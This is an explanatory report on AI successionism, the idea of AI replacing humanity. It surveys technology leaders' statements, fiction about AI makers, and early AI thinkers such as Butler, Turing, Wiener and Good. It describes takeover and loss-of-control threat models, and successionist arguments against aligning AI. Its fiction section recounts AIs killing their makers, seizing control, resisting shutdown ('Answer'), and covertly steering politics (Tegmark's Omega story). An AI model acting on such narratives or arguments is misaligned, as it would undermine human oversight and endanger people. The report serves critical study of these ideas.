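# AI as humanity's successor: the creator-god vision among technology leaders

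## What does it mean to call AI humanity's successor?

AI succession is the passing of dominance, on Earth or beyond it, from humans to artificial intelligence. The term applies whether humans die out or live on under machines that make the important decisions. Some technology leaders and AI researchers expect their own work to bring succession about, and some of them think it would be a good thing. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of thinking about self-reproducing machines, traces the idea of succession back 150 years, to writers such as Samuel Butler and Karel Čapek who suggested that people were building their own successors.

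Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, coined the term "worthy successor" for an AI valuable enough that humanity should be willing to hand the future to it. In September 2025 he organised an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave for coming and said that he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you", according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

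Carson and Faggella could agree on every technical forecast and still have this argument. Separating the successor idea into its parts helps show what they disagree about.

### A maker, a product and a story

The creator-god vision is the idea that AI builders are creating a new kind of being, a god, or both. It has three components, and people who accept one often accept the others without noticing.

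The idea of AI as humanity's successor needs a maker who automates intelligence itself. Earlier machines took over weaving or arithmetic and left people to invent the next machine. If an AI can do the inventing too, this "master automator" performs the last act of automation required of any human. Such makers are usually called Promethean, after the Titan who stole fire for humans, because they take a power that once belonged to gods. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert statements, gives a sober account of the mechanism. It describes a point at which AI systems do most or all of the work of improving AI. Human researchers then no longer limit the pace, though computing power and energy might, unless AI also speeds up the design and production of chips.

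The product is a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at practically every intellectual task. Some experts set the bar higher, at an AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. A superintelligence would not necessarily become humanity's successor. One camp that Amadori and colleagues describe expects whoever builds it first to control it and use it to overpower every rival. In that future, a very small number of humans would still rule. Another camp expects the builders to lose control, which would likely result in human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Machines could then take humanity's dominant place.

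Humans could lose control without AI becoming their successor. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It points out that people can lose this ability through AI disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. If a civilisation collapsed in this way, it would have no successor.

The idea of AI as humanity's successor also includes a story that gives the change of rulers cosmic importance. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon". The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement dating from 2022 that wants AI developed as fast as possible and gives biological life no special standing. He calls it a "meta-religion", and its faith is in the universe's drive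 towards more intelligent systems. Someone can reject this story and still expect AI to automate AI research and machine rule to follow, but regard the outcome as an industrial accident.

People hold different versions of the vision depending on how much of the story they keep. In a grandiose version, AI becomes a ruler, a god or an heir, and its makers have a cosmic role. In a domesticated version, an equally powerful AI is a tool, a colleague or a servant of human purposes, which is roughly what Carson was asking for.

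### Expecting it and wanting it

"AI will replace us" can express a forecast or a hope. AI successionism is the view that this replacement would be good or that nobody should resist it, which is different from predicting that it will happen.

The difference between expecting AI to take control and welcoming it is clearest among people who worry about AI professionally. Those who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence mostly reason that the techniques for keeping control will not be ready in time, and they offer this as a warning. Teslo, a writer who had recently moved to San Francisco, describes a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories and who told her that, once superintelligence exists, he could see no option except rule by a (hopefully benevolent) AI. He thought this much better than what he feared most, which was that everyone might die, but he also said, "It's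 not my preferred outcome."

Problems arise when a speaker moves from predicting that AI will succeed humanity to saying that we should accept it. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward), as holding that succession to AI "is inevitable" and that "we should not resist" it. The forecast alone doesn't support the advice, since people can have good reason to resist something inevitable, as doctors do when they work to delay death. The advice needs a further premise, either that resistance would do harm or that the result is worth having.

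*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why the idea spreads, defines the term more loosely. It counts as successionist any ideology that frames the replacement of humanity as some combination of desirable, heroic or inevitable. Including inevitability makes sense in an essay about spread, since believing that something is coming anyway can make it easier to embrace. But the definition seems too broad for classifying people, because if inevitability alone were enough, Teslo's resigned engineer would belong in the same group as Faggella.

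Arguments also mix forecasts with value judgments. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disputes about AI risk, treats the question of whether AI is humanity's protector or its successor as a disagreement about both. It attributes to four speakers the argument that machines can carry Earth's life, and with it humanity's legacy, beyond the planet. Someone could accept the claim about spaceflight and still doubt that a legacy without people is worth much.

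People who welcome succession accuse those who favour humans over AI of speciesism, which means favouring a being only because of its species. The charge comes from philosophers and activists who criticised how humans treat animals. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes how applying it to AI recasts a defence of humanity as bigotry against digital minds. But someone who favours humans because humans can suffer, and who doubts that any machine can, has given a reason other than species, so they are not being speciesist even if they are wrong about machines.

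### Built from nothing, or made out of us

Among people who want something other than present-day humans to run the future, it matters where they want that successor to come from. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026), the philosopher Émile Torres complained that journalists had focused on one kind of successor and overlooked another. According to Torres, AI successionists want autonomous superintelligences to be built from scratch and then displace humanity, the way an invasive species displaces an island's native species. Many others in Silicon Valley reject that and want future beings to be transformed versions of people, perhaps of themselves.

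Transhumanism is the older name for much of the hope for transformation. It is the view that humans should use technology to transform themselves, for example by greatly extending their lives, merging with machines, or "uploading" a mind into software. Posthumanism is the more radical hope for descendants that are no longer human at all, though the term has other senses in academic philosophy. The adjective "posthuman" is ambiguous because writers apply it both to an upgraded person and to a machine that was never a person.

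The investor Peter Thiel envisions a transformed humanity. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes an interview in which a *New York Times* columnist asked Thiel whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated at length before saying yes, then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. A critic might say that the human race would not survive such changes, while Thiel would presumably say that it would survive and be improved.

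People's attitudes to alignment are often a better guide than their vocabulary to whether they are successionists. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend. People who hope a superintelligence will transform them need alignment, because they want it to transform them in the way they choose. The successionists whom Vox describes think it is wrong to even try to align AI with human values, since AIs could become our moral superiors. So someone who wants superintelligence soon and also wants it thoroughly aligned is probably not a successionist, even if they describe it in cosmic terms.

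Four invented statements show how the two questions combine.

| | Expects it without wanting it | Wants it, or thinks nobody should resist it |
|---|---|---|
| The successor is a machine built from nothing | "Machines will be running the world by 2060, and I would stop them if I could." | "Our machines will be better than we are, and we should make way for them." |
| The successor is a transformed human | "People will have to wire themselves into computers just to keep up. I dread it." | "I want my grandchildren to upload their minds and leave the body behind." |

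Only the statement at the top right is AI successionism. The one below it is transhumanism, moving closer to posthumanism if the speaker doesn't mind whether anything recognisably human is left. Teslo's engineer goes at the top left. Real quotations can be harder to place. Torres reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argues that merging with machines is the only way "we" will survive superintelligence. His claim is about transformed humans, but its column depends on whether he is describing a hope or a necessity, and the sentence could be either.

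The line between built and transformed successors also blurs when people claim kinship with their machines. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called future machines "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". By that reasoning, whatever humans make descends from them, so no successor is built from nothing. Calling the machines children does not settle whether this kind of descent preserves anything people care about. A plainer way to sort successors is to ask whether any person alive before the change is supposed to exist, in some form, after it.

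The table also leaves out what happens to everybody else. A person who says "make way" may picture extinction or a comfortable retirement. Torres separates a replacement view from a coexistence view, but doubts that coexistence could last. Teslo uses a newer word, "handoverism", for the idea that humanity survives but entrusts the direction of its future to AI, and she keeps "successionism" for those who would accept the end of the species. Handover still counts as succession in the broad sense, since dominance passes to the machines either way. But a supporter of handover has not said it is acceptable for people to die, and it would be unfair to quote them as if they had.

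### How much a quotation can bear

Much of what the public knows about these views comes from a post, a pause in an interview or a remark over drinks, and some of these are better evidence than others.

Signed, published writing is the best evidence of what a person is prepared to defend. When Verdon writes that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it does not matter whether minds run on flesh or silicon, readers can check the context and hold him to the claim. Recorded talks and interviews are almost as good. They are less considered, so they preserve reactions that a writer would edit out, but those reactions are easy to overinterpret. The Thiel interview preserves a hesitation that he would surely have cut from an essay, but his answer was yes, and the hesitation shows little more than that he found the question difficult or badly put.

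Short posts are also first-hand evidence, but readers can interpret them in different ways. In early October 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that propagating superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the operating system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, presents the post alongside reactions to it. The AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI, summarizing a week or so of Musk's statements, said Musk had claimed that we are building a successor species. The post itself supports a narrower reading, in which the spread of superintelligence is a success and the role of biological life is to start it. Musk does not say whether humans would still exist afterwards, though a bootloader does stay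 on the machine after it has run.

Views that critics infer should be kept separate from views a person has stated, because even a careful inference may not match what the person said. Torres lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among examples of "pro-extinctionists" while granting that he would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports that Amodei rejected the idea that he or his company supports handover, but argues that such support is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The disavowal is the best evidence of Amodei's stated position. Williams may have found a real tension in Amodei's essays, which readers can check, but the other leaders' statements are evidence of their own views rather than his.

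Second-hand reports are weaker evidence still. In the best-known example, Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Musk of "speciesism" in 2015. The remark comes from a private argument that other people have retold. Their account may well be accurate, but nobody can check the exact wording or whether Page was half joking, and a single word is weak evidence of his worldview.

People say things anonymously that they would not say under their own names. Vox could attend the New York symposium only if it named nobody but the keynote speakers, and its reporter heard franker statements than most companies would publish, including a laboratory researcher's cheerful acceptance of human extinction. If the reporting is honest, the remark shows that at least one person in such a job holds this view, or enjoys claiming to in casual conversation. It cannot show how many colleagues agree or whether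 the speaker influences what the laboratory builds.

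## How does fiction portray the maker of a new dominant intelligence?

For centuries, novelists, playwrights and screenwriters have decided what their fictional makers want, whereas reporters have to infer what AI builders want from posts and interviews. These stories supply the roles people use when they talk about building a superintelligence, though they are no guide to what a real one would do. Four questions make the roles easier to compare: what the maker wants, what the maker produces, who ends up in charge, and how the author judges the maker.

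### Stolen fire and a new species

The label "Promethean" comes from Prometheus, who shapes humans from clay in later versions of his story but not in the oldest surviving ones. In Hesiod's *Theogony* and *Works and Days*, Greek poems from around 700 BC, he steals fire from Zeus, the king of the gods, and carries it to humans in a hollow fennel stalk. Zeus chains him up and sends an eagle to eat his liver, which grows back every night. To punish humans as well, Zeus has the craftsman god Hephaestus mould a woman out of earth, Pandora, who opens a jar and lets hardship and disease into the world. Zeus remains in charge throughout, and Hesiod's moral is that nobody can evade his will.

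The only artificial being in Hesiod's story is Pandora, a weapon that the ruling gods commission. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026), a review of the cultural assumptions behind AI, places Pandora and the bronze giant Talos at the start of a long tradition in which humans create consciousness and it either obeys them or turns on them. Pandora fits that tradition badly, because no human makes her and she does exactly the harm her makers intended.

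*Prometheus Bound*, an Athenian tragedy traditionally credited to Aeschylus, gives Prometheus a fuller motive for stealing fire. He pities humans, and he boasts of having taught them numbers, writing, medicine and every other art they have. He also says that Zeus meant to wipe out the human race and create a new one when he took power, and that only Prometheus stood in the way. In this play, Prometheus prevented humanity's replacement, although people now use his name for those who would build its successor. Prometheus also knows that Zeus faces a successor of his own, because Zeus is due to father a son stronger than himself. The playwright seems to sympathize mostly with Prometheus, though the chorus tells him that he thinks too highly of mortals.

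In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus* (1818), Victor Frankenstein, a student of chemistry and anatomy, wants glory, a cure for death, and thanks from the beings he creates. "A new species would bless me as its creator and source," he imagines, adding that no father could deserve a child's gratitude so completely. He gives no thought to what he might owe the species in return. He makes a single creature, about eight feet tall and far stronger and hardier than a human, and runs away the night the creature comes to life. The creature teaches himself to speak and read by spying on a family. Everyone rejects him, and he starts to kill, then asks Victor to make him a mate.

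Victor agrees, but partway through the work he thinks about succession for the first time. The pair might have children, and then "a race of devils would be propagated upon the earth", putting human survival in doubt. He had once wanted a new species to worship him, but he now expects one to threaten humanity, so he tears the unfinished body apart and refuses to go on. "You are my creator, but I am your master," the creature tells him. The creature's mastery is limited to Victor's own life. He murders Victor's closest friend and his bride and draws him into the Arctic, where Victor dies and the creature leaves to burn himself.

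In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the creature argues his own case at length and complains mostly that Victor abandoned him. On that view, Victor's great fault was deserting his creation, and a more dutiful maker might have avoided disaster. Victor admits very little fault. As he dies, he says of his past conduct, "nor do I find it blameable". He warns his listener against ambition, then partly withdraws the warning because "another may succeed".

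### Two Rossums and a factory

Victor works alone at the top of a house, but a century later, in 1920, the Czech writer Karel Čapek set the making of artificial people in a factory. His play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. In Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair's English stage version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), the Robots are flesh and blood. The factory mixes their ingredients in kneading troughs and spins their nerves in a mill. Harry Domin, the general manager, tells a visitor named Helena Glory how the Robots came to be made.

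Old Rossum, a physiologist, discovered a substance that behaved like living matter. By Domin's account, he tried to copy a human being in every detail because he "wanted to become a sort of scientific substitute for God" and prove that God was no longer necessary. After ten years, he had made a man who lived for three days. His relative young Rossum, an engineer, thought it absurd to spend ten years on something nature does faster, and shut the old man in a laboratory. He decided that a worker didn't need to feel happiness or play the piano, so he left those abilities out. Domin says that the best worker is the cheapest one, and that young Rossum "rejected man and made the Robot".

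These are the grandiose and the domesticated motives, together in one business. Domin is not a neutral witness, because he is repeating company gossip about two dead men to a young woman he wants to impress. But Alquist, the company's builder, describes the founders in much the same way, though he disagrees with Domin about nearly everything else. He says the old one cared about his "Godless tricks" and the young one about his fortune.

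The two motives soon mix. Young Rossum, the practical man, went on to "play at being God" himself by building Robots twelve feet tall, whose limbs kept snapping off. Domin's sales talk also moves from business to grander aims. His colleagues quote a price of $150 for a Robot, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and a running cost of three-quarters of a cent an hour. From those figures Domin predicts a world without poverty in which man, free of all labour, "will be Lord of creation" and the Robots will be servants. Near the end he admits that he had hoped for an aristocracy of the whole human race, "and maybe more than man", which would probably make him a transhumanist today.

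Čapek shows in detail how the servants come to rule. American workers revolt against the Robots who have taken their jobs, and people arm the Robots against the rebels. Governments then buy Robots as soldiers, and wars multiply. Women stop having children. The universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies, and manufacturers keep ordering Robots. When Helena asks whether anyone has demanded a complete halt, Dr. Gall, the head of physiological research, replies that "No one has courage." Robots at Le Havre form an organisation, which issues a manifesto ordering Robots everywhere to kill all humans, spare the factories and go back to work.

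Domin mistakenly believes for a morning that the revolt has failed, and he plans to keep control of a dangerous product by making more of it. New factories in every country will turn out "National Robots" of different colours and languages, and the company will encourage them to hate one another so that they never again unite against people. Just after he explains this, his colleague Fabry comes in with the manifesto.

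With Robots surrounding the house, the managers argue over whose fault it is. Gall confesses that he secretly altered some of the Robots, making them more irritable and more human. He says he did it "For my own satisfaction," though Helena insists that she asked him to, hoping that Robots with souls would understand people better. Busman, the business manager, points out that Gall improved only a few hundred, about one for every million ordinary Robots. He blames the number of Robots, which he says was set by customers' demand. Čapek gives both explanations some support. Radius, who leads the attack, is one of Gall's improved Robots and has announced, "I don't want a master." But without mass production he would have had no army. The catastrophe seems to require both old Rossum's wish to make real people and young Rossum's wish to make cheap ones.

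Čapek's own judgment is probably closest to Alquist's: "For our own selfish ends, for profit, for progress, we have destroyed mankind." Yet he allows Domin a real defence. Domin despises the shareholders' dividends, and he hates poverty and the way hard labour breaks people. Even on the last day of civilisation, he says he does not regret the Robots and calls them "a colossal achievement". But he also says that he worked "for my own satisfaction", the same words Gall uses about his experiment, so both the philanthropist and the curious scientist turn out to have been pleasing themselves.

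The Robots win, then discover that they cannot make more of themselves because Helena has burned the only copies of Rossum's formula. Eight million die in the first year. They have spared one human, Alquist, because he works with his hands, and they order him to rediscover the secret of life, but he can't. When he asks why they killed everyone else, Radius answers, "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings. Read history." Then two of the newer Robots, Primus and a female Robot whom Gall named Helena, each offer to die in place of the other. Alquist calls them Adam and Eve and sends them out into the world.

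A synopsis printed with the 1923 edition says of this ending that "mankind is about to start afresh". That is generous, since every human but one elderly builder is dead and the new couple were made in a factory. If the couple count as mankind, it is because they can love and grieve, and a reader who accepts them on those grounds has already granted much of what successionists ask for. The ending is much less comforting to anyone who thinks the murdered people mattered for their own sakes.

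### Machines that become God

Old Rossum wanted to show that God was unnecessary. In American science fiction of the 1950s, the machine takes God's place, and its makers become less important. In Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954), engineers link the computers of 96 billion planets into a single machine, and an official asks it whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies. When Dwar Ev, who soldered the last connection, leaps for the off switch, lightning from a clear sky kills him and fuses the switch shut.

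Brown gives his makers little motive beyond wanting the combined knowledge of all the galaxies. They switch the machine on at a televised ceremony. None of them is mad, greedy or especially proud. Their mistake is to ask the important question only after making the connection. All the power passes to the machine in a single sentence, and Brown doesn't reveal its plans, except that it won't let anyone turn it off.

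Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956) ends with a computer that is equally divine but has no malice. In 2061, two tipsy technicians bet five dollars on whether humanity can ever reverse entropy, the running down of the universe, and ask a giant computer called Multivac. It replies that it lacks the data to answer, and its descendants give the same reply over trillions of years. Multivac already adjusts and corrects itself because humans are too slow to do it, and in later ages each computer designs and builds the next. This is the master automator's achievement, but Asimov assigns it to no one in particular, and people have long since stopped making the machines by the time one becomes divine.

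There is no takeover either. Human minds eventually merge with the last computer one at a time, each losing its separate identity in a way that was "somehow not a loss but a gain". The computer keeps working alone after the stars have died, solely to answer the question people had given it. When it finds the answer, no one is left to hear it, so the computer demonstrates the answer by saying "LET THERE BE LIGHT!"

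Asimov thus gives his machine a godlike role and the temperament of a good servant. The hopeful ending assumes that the computer never acquires a purpose of its own and that merging with it is good for those who merge. Asimov says that merging is "somehow" a gain but doesn't explain how, and a sceptic about uploading would want an explanation.

### The genius in his compound

Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014) returns to the individual maker, now a rich man who runs a search-engine company. Nathan Bateman lives in a remote compound that visitors reach by helicopter. He has built Ava, a robot with a woman's face, and invites Caleb, a young programmer from his firm, to judge whether she is conscious. In the dialogue given by Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)*, Caleb says that if Nathan has made a conscious machine, "it's not the history of man. That's the history of gods." A little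 later, Nathan misquotes this as "You're not a man, you're God" and looks forward to telling it that way in public. Caleb protests that he never said it. Nathan has turned a remark about the importance of the event into a compliment to himself.

When Caleb asks why he built Ava, Nathan replies that strong AI was always coming and that only the date was in doubt. He calmly predicts that AIs will one day look back on humans as we look at fossils, as primitive apes "all set for extinction", and he carries on building. He treats the fact that strong AI is inevitable as reason enough to build it himself, though he never says that he wants humans to die out.

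Nathan also has uglier motives. He has kept a series of female robots captive, uses them for sex, and intends to wipe Ava's memory when he builds her replacement. Ava wins Caleb's sympathy, gets him to unlock the doors, kills Nathan with another robot's help, and leaves Caleb trapped inside. At the end she stands unknown in a city crowd, in control of only herself. Garland seems to condemn Nathan more for imprisoning his robots than for building them, which brings the film close to *Frankenstein*, since both makers suffer for how they treat their creatures.

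Ridley Scott's *Alien: Covenant* (2017) has a grander maker, the industrialist Peter Weyland, who also appears in Scott's earlier *Prometheus* (2012). The fan site Scified quotes his boast "We are the gods now" and an early draft of the *Prometheus* script, in which he explains his fortune by saying, "what does God spend his time doing? And I go and do that." In the opening scene of *Covenant*, Weyland has just activated David, an android he calls his son, and wants his help finding humanity's creator. David chooses his own name after looking at Michelangelo's statue, as PopMatters' *An Android's Dream* recounts, then points out that he is looking at his creator while Weyland is still searching for his. When David agrees to serve and then adds, "You will die. I will not," in dialogue quoted in Film Colossus' *Literary analysis of Alien*, Weyland tells him to fetch the tea.

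David later wipes out the inhabitants of a planet and spends years there breeding monsters in search of a perfect organism. By the end he has taken the place of Walter, a more obedient android of the same design, and controls a ship full of sleeping colonists. Film Colossus interprets the urge to create, in both Weyland and David, as a wish to prove oneself the equal of one's own creator. If so, David has inherited his maker's ambition. Scott's version of succession also continues past the first successor, because David wants something of his own design to succeed him.

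### Counting the makers

Nathan and Weyland could be memorable exceptions, so a count across many films is useful. In *Who Makes AI?*, Cave, Dihal and colleagues (2023) compiled a list of 1,413 popular or influential films, chosen by revenue or prizes. Of these, 142 films from 1920 to 2020 featured AI, and 86 of the 142 showed or referred to its makers. They classified 116 makers from these films, including a few robots, aliens and whole corporations.

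Nine of the 116 makers (8 percent) were female, compared with 22 percent of AI professionals in real life. The earliest woman was Frau Farbissina in the first *Austin Powers* comedy, in 1997. Of the 38 makers the researchers classed as geniuses, 37 were male. In 19 films (22 percent of those with a maker), a man creates a human-like AI to satisfy a desire of his own. Most often he wants to replace a lost loved one; other men build an ideal lover or a copy of themselves. Writing about the study elsewhere, Cave and colleagues describe men in "Frankenstein-esque roles" and "anti-social geniuses with God complexes".

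Their figures support calling the maker male much more than calling him a lone genius. The researchers coded only a third of the makers as geniuses. A company made the AI in 32 films, ten of which had no individual scientist in charge, and the military made it in another ten films. Corporate makers like the factory in *R.U.R.* are about as common on screen as lone makers like Frankenstein. The sample leans towards hits and prizewinners. Because the researchers were studying gender, they did not count how often the maker loses control or the AI ends up ruling.

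The image of the scientist working alone in an isolated laboratory is much older than cinema. *Frankenstein 2.0*, a study of bioengineers in science fiction films, traces it to medieval portrayals of alchemists as mad and secretive. It also cites surveys from the second half of the twentieth century, including a 1957 survey of American high school pupils, which found that the public pictured scientists in much the same way.

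In the University of Cambridge's *Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender inequality in AI*, Cave says that technologists such as Elon Musk have deliberately cultivated "genius" personas based on characters like Iron Man, the billionaire inventor of the Marvel films. This is Cave's interpretation of Musk. Such a persona might help founders claim authority, according to Schmer-Galunder. She compares founders who present themselves as visionaries to the Trobriand Islanders, whose myths about where their ancestors emerged from the ground served to justify present claims to land, as the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski found. The comparison is suggestive, but the founder's choice of character matters, because Iron Man is a hero, whereas the stories of Nathan and Domin end badly for them.

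### A team with good intentions

The physicist Max Tegmark opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story in which the makers do not lose. In the excerpt Nautilus published as *The Last Invention of Man*, a technology company's chief executive has handpicked a secret group, the Omega Team, for their brilliance, ambition and idealism. They want to help humanity and are convinced that if they didn't build general AI first, "someone less idealistic would". Tegmark compares them to the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project.

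The Omegas give the name Prometheus, once used for the maker, to their AI. They design it to excel at one task, programming AI systems, and switch it on at nine on a Friday morning. It is slightly worse at the job than they are but vastly faster, and by two in the afternoon the fifth version has far exceeded their performance targets. That night it starts earning money by doing small online tasks under false names. It soon brings in a million dollars a day, which the Omegas use to launch an entertainment company that sells films the AI has made. They then pass off its inventions as the work of start-ups around the world, and later launch free news channels that win the audience's trust before steering its politics. The channels promote democracy, lower taxes and open borders, with the hidden aim "to erode all previous power structures in the world". Within a few years an alliance of Omega-backed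 companies is effectively a world government.

The Omegas fear throughout the story that Prometheus will escape. They keep it off the internet and run its programs inside a stripped-down simulated computer called Pandora's Box, which wipes its memory after every task. They restrict its software tightly but do very little to limit its influence on people. Engineers build what Prometheus designs, the Omegas follow its plan for expansion, and voters elect candidates it has selected. Tegmark never shows it deceiving its makers, so the humans are formally in charge, as some experts expect the first builders of superintelligence to be. But almost every important decision in the second half of the story seems to start as the machine's advice.

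Tegmark also withholds judgement, unlike the other writers. Most people in his story are better off, and say so in polls. But without noticing, they have lost self-government to a group that lied to them, bribed officials and organised coups. He ends the story just as the planet comes under a single power for the first time, and asks what the Omegas' plan was. The only evidence he gives that the plan was good is the team's high opinion of itself, though readers who like the Omegas tend to assume that it was.

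### What the makers have in common

The makers are secretive even more often than they are geniuses. Victor tells nobody what he is doing, Gall alters the Robots without telling his colleagues, Nathan makes his guest sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the Omegas deceive the world. Other people learn only afterwards about a decision that concerns everyone. Brown's engineers are an exception because they work in front of cameras, though the public only watches.

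The makers also tend to expect gratitude or service, and they are slow to repent when they don't receive it. Victor and Domin have little else in common, but both see the destruction and still decline to call their work a mistake. The makers are often male and work in isolated places, although neither Asimov's robots nor Samuel Butler's evolving machines have a memorable inventor.

The makers' motives vary widely and predict the outcome poorly. Domin's hatred of poverty contributes to the end of the human race, while a drunken bet in Asimov's story leads to the rebirth of the universe. Because authors choose their endings, the stories aren't evidence about the real odds, but a builder who cites his good intentions will find little support in them. The final distribution of power varies just as widely, from a lone robot in a crowd to a computer that becomes God. In the Omegas' case, humans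 may still hold power.

Almost no human maker in these works sets out to have humanity replaced. Victor wants worshippers, Domin wants every human to be an aristocrat, Weyland wants an answer about his own origins, and the Omegas want to help. When humans do lose their place, it happens by accident, through neglect, or because the machine decides it. Nathan comes closest, but he only predicts extinction and is indifferent to it. The character who plainly prefers a world without people, David, is an android.

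## How did the idea enter AI research?

The idea entered AI research through satire. In 1951 Alan Turing, whose mathematics underlies modern computing, told an audience in Manchester to expect machines to take control one day, and referred them to a comic novel by Samuel Butler for how that might happen. Over the next half-century, other scientists explained how machines could take over and predicted when, and a few gave reasons to welcome it.

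### Butler's next ruling kind

According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about mechanisation and evolution, Butler got hold of *On the Origin of Species* as a young Englishman in New Zealand, and wrestled with Darwin's theory in many of his later works. In June 1863 he sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. In it he describes machinery as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from some primordial creature. He argues that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. When he asks which creature will next hold supremacy over the earth, he answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

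In Butler's account, machines rise without conquest because people make them a little more powerful and self-regulating every day, finding each improvement convenient. He predicts that man will eventually be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and probably better off than in his present wild state. He expects the machines to treat us kindly because they will need us to feed, mend and breed them. Butler admits that this kindness could end if machines learned to reproduce alone, though he thinks "a fertile union between two steam engines" is some way off. He also expects machines to be our moral superiors, free of jealousy, greed and guilt.

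Then he abruptly calls for "war to the death" against every machine. He says that anyone who objects that this is impossible proves that our servitude has already begun.

It is hard to say how much of this he meant. He remarks in passing that being eaten by humans has added greatly to animals' happiness, which suggests that he is mocking humans' complacency about ruling animals as much as predicting that machines will rule humans. But his point about dependence holds either way, because people can lose the ability to live without their machines even if no machine ever wants anything.

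### Turing expects machines to take control

Butler developed the letter's ideas in *Erewhon* (1872), the novel Turing cited, whose inhabitants have destroyed their machines for fear of being overtaken. Turing's lecture, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), concerned machines that learn from experience. He assumed for the sake of argument that they were possible and asked what would follow. He said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, he added, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places this passage near the start of a timeline of such arguments.

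Turing replaced Butler's slow breeding of machines with learning, which an engineer could try to build. He didn't say he wanted the result. In a radio talk the same year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he supposed that we might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he said, we should "as a species, feel greatly humbled".

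Turing had also compared thinking machines to children in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In response to the theological objection that only God can give a thing a soul, he argued that building such machines would usurp God's power no more than having children does. He was defending researchers against a charge of impiety and did not claim that machines should succeed humanity.

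### Wiener on people who worship gadgets

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), took the religious comparison much further in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He starts from a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that improved at checkers by playing. Wiener writes that anyone who builds a machine to play against has taken on the role of a "limited creator". He uses God's contest with the Devil in the Book of Job to ask whether a creator can lose to something he made, and thinks that a creator with less than infinite power could.

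Wiener's warning is aimed at people, though. The "gadget worshiper" is an engineer or manager who admires machines because they are free of human limits. Wiener suspects that this person also wants to put responsibility for dangerous decisions on a device, a motive that is harder to prove in any single case. Such a master has always chosen meek subordinates, and a machine never objects to an order. Wiener mentions the Robots of *R.U.R.* as an example of what the gadget worshiper wants. Because this person wants a perfect slave and has no thought of a successor, Wiener is attacking what this report calls a domesticated version of the vision.

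Wiener gives an early statement of the alignment problem, using W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A couple wish on a magic talisman for £200 and receive the money as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. Wiener expects learning machines to be as literal as the talisman, giving people what they ask for even when they should have asked for something else. A machine programmed to win a war game will pursue victory as its program defines it, even if that exterminates its own side. People normally avoid such results by checking progress and turning back in time, and he says he would hate to ride in a self-steering car that had no handle for taking over.

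Wiener's remedy is to divide the work so that people keep the judgments that depend on human purposes. For example, a machine might offer alternative translations and an expert would choose among them. He assumes that any sensible man puts human purposes first, so he offers no argument against someone who doesn't, and until then he had hardly needed one.

### Good's last invention

I. J. Good, a statistician who broke codes with Turing during the war, outlined how machines could quickly surpass people. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicts an "explosion" once a machine is good enough to design a better one. He says this will lead to utopia or to human extermination, depending on how the machines handle it, and that the important thing is to give them the aim of serving human beings.

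Good described the stages in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). The hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, one could probably build the equivalent of a human baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Science would then advance far faster than ever before, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also thought a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead.

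The famous version is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.
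5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

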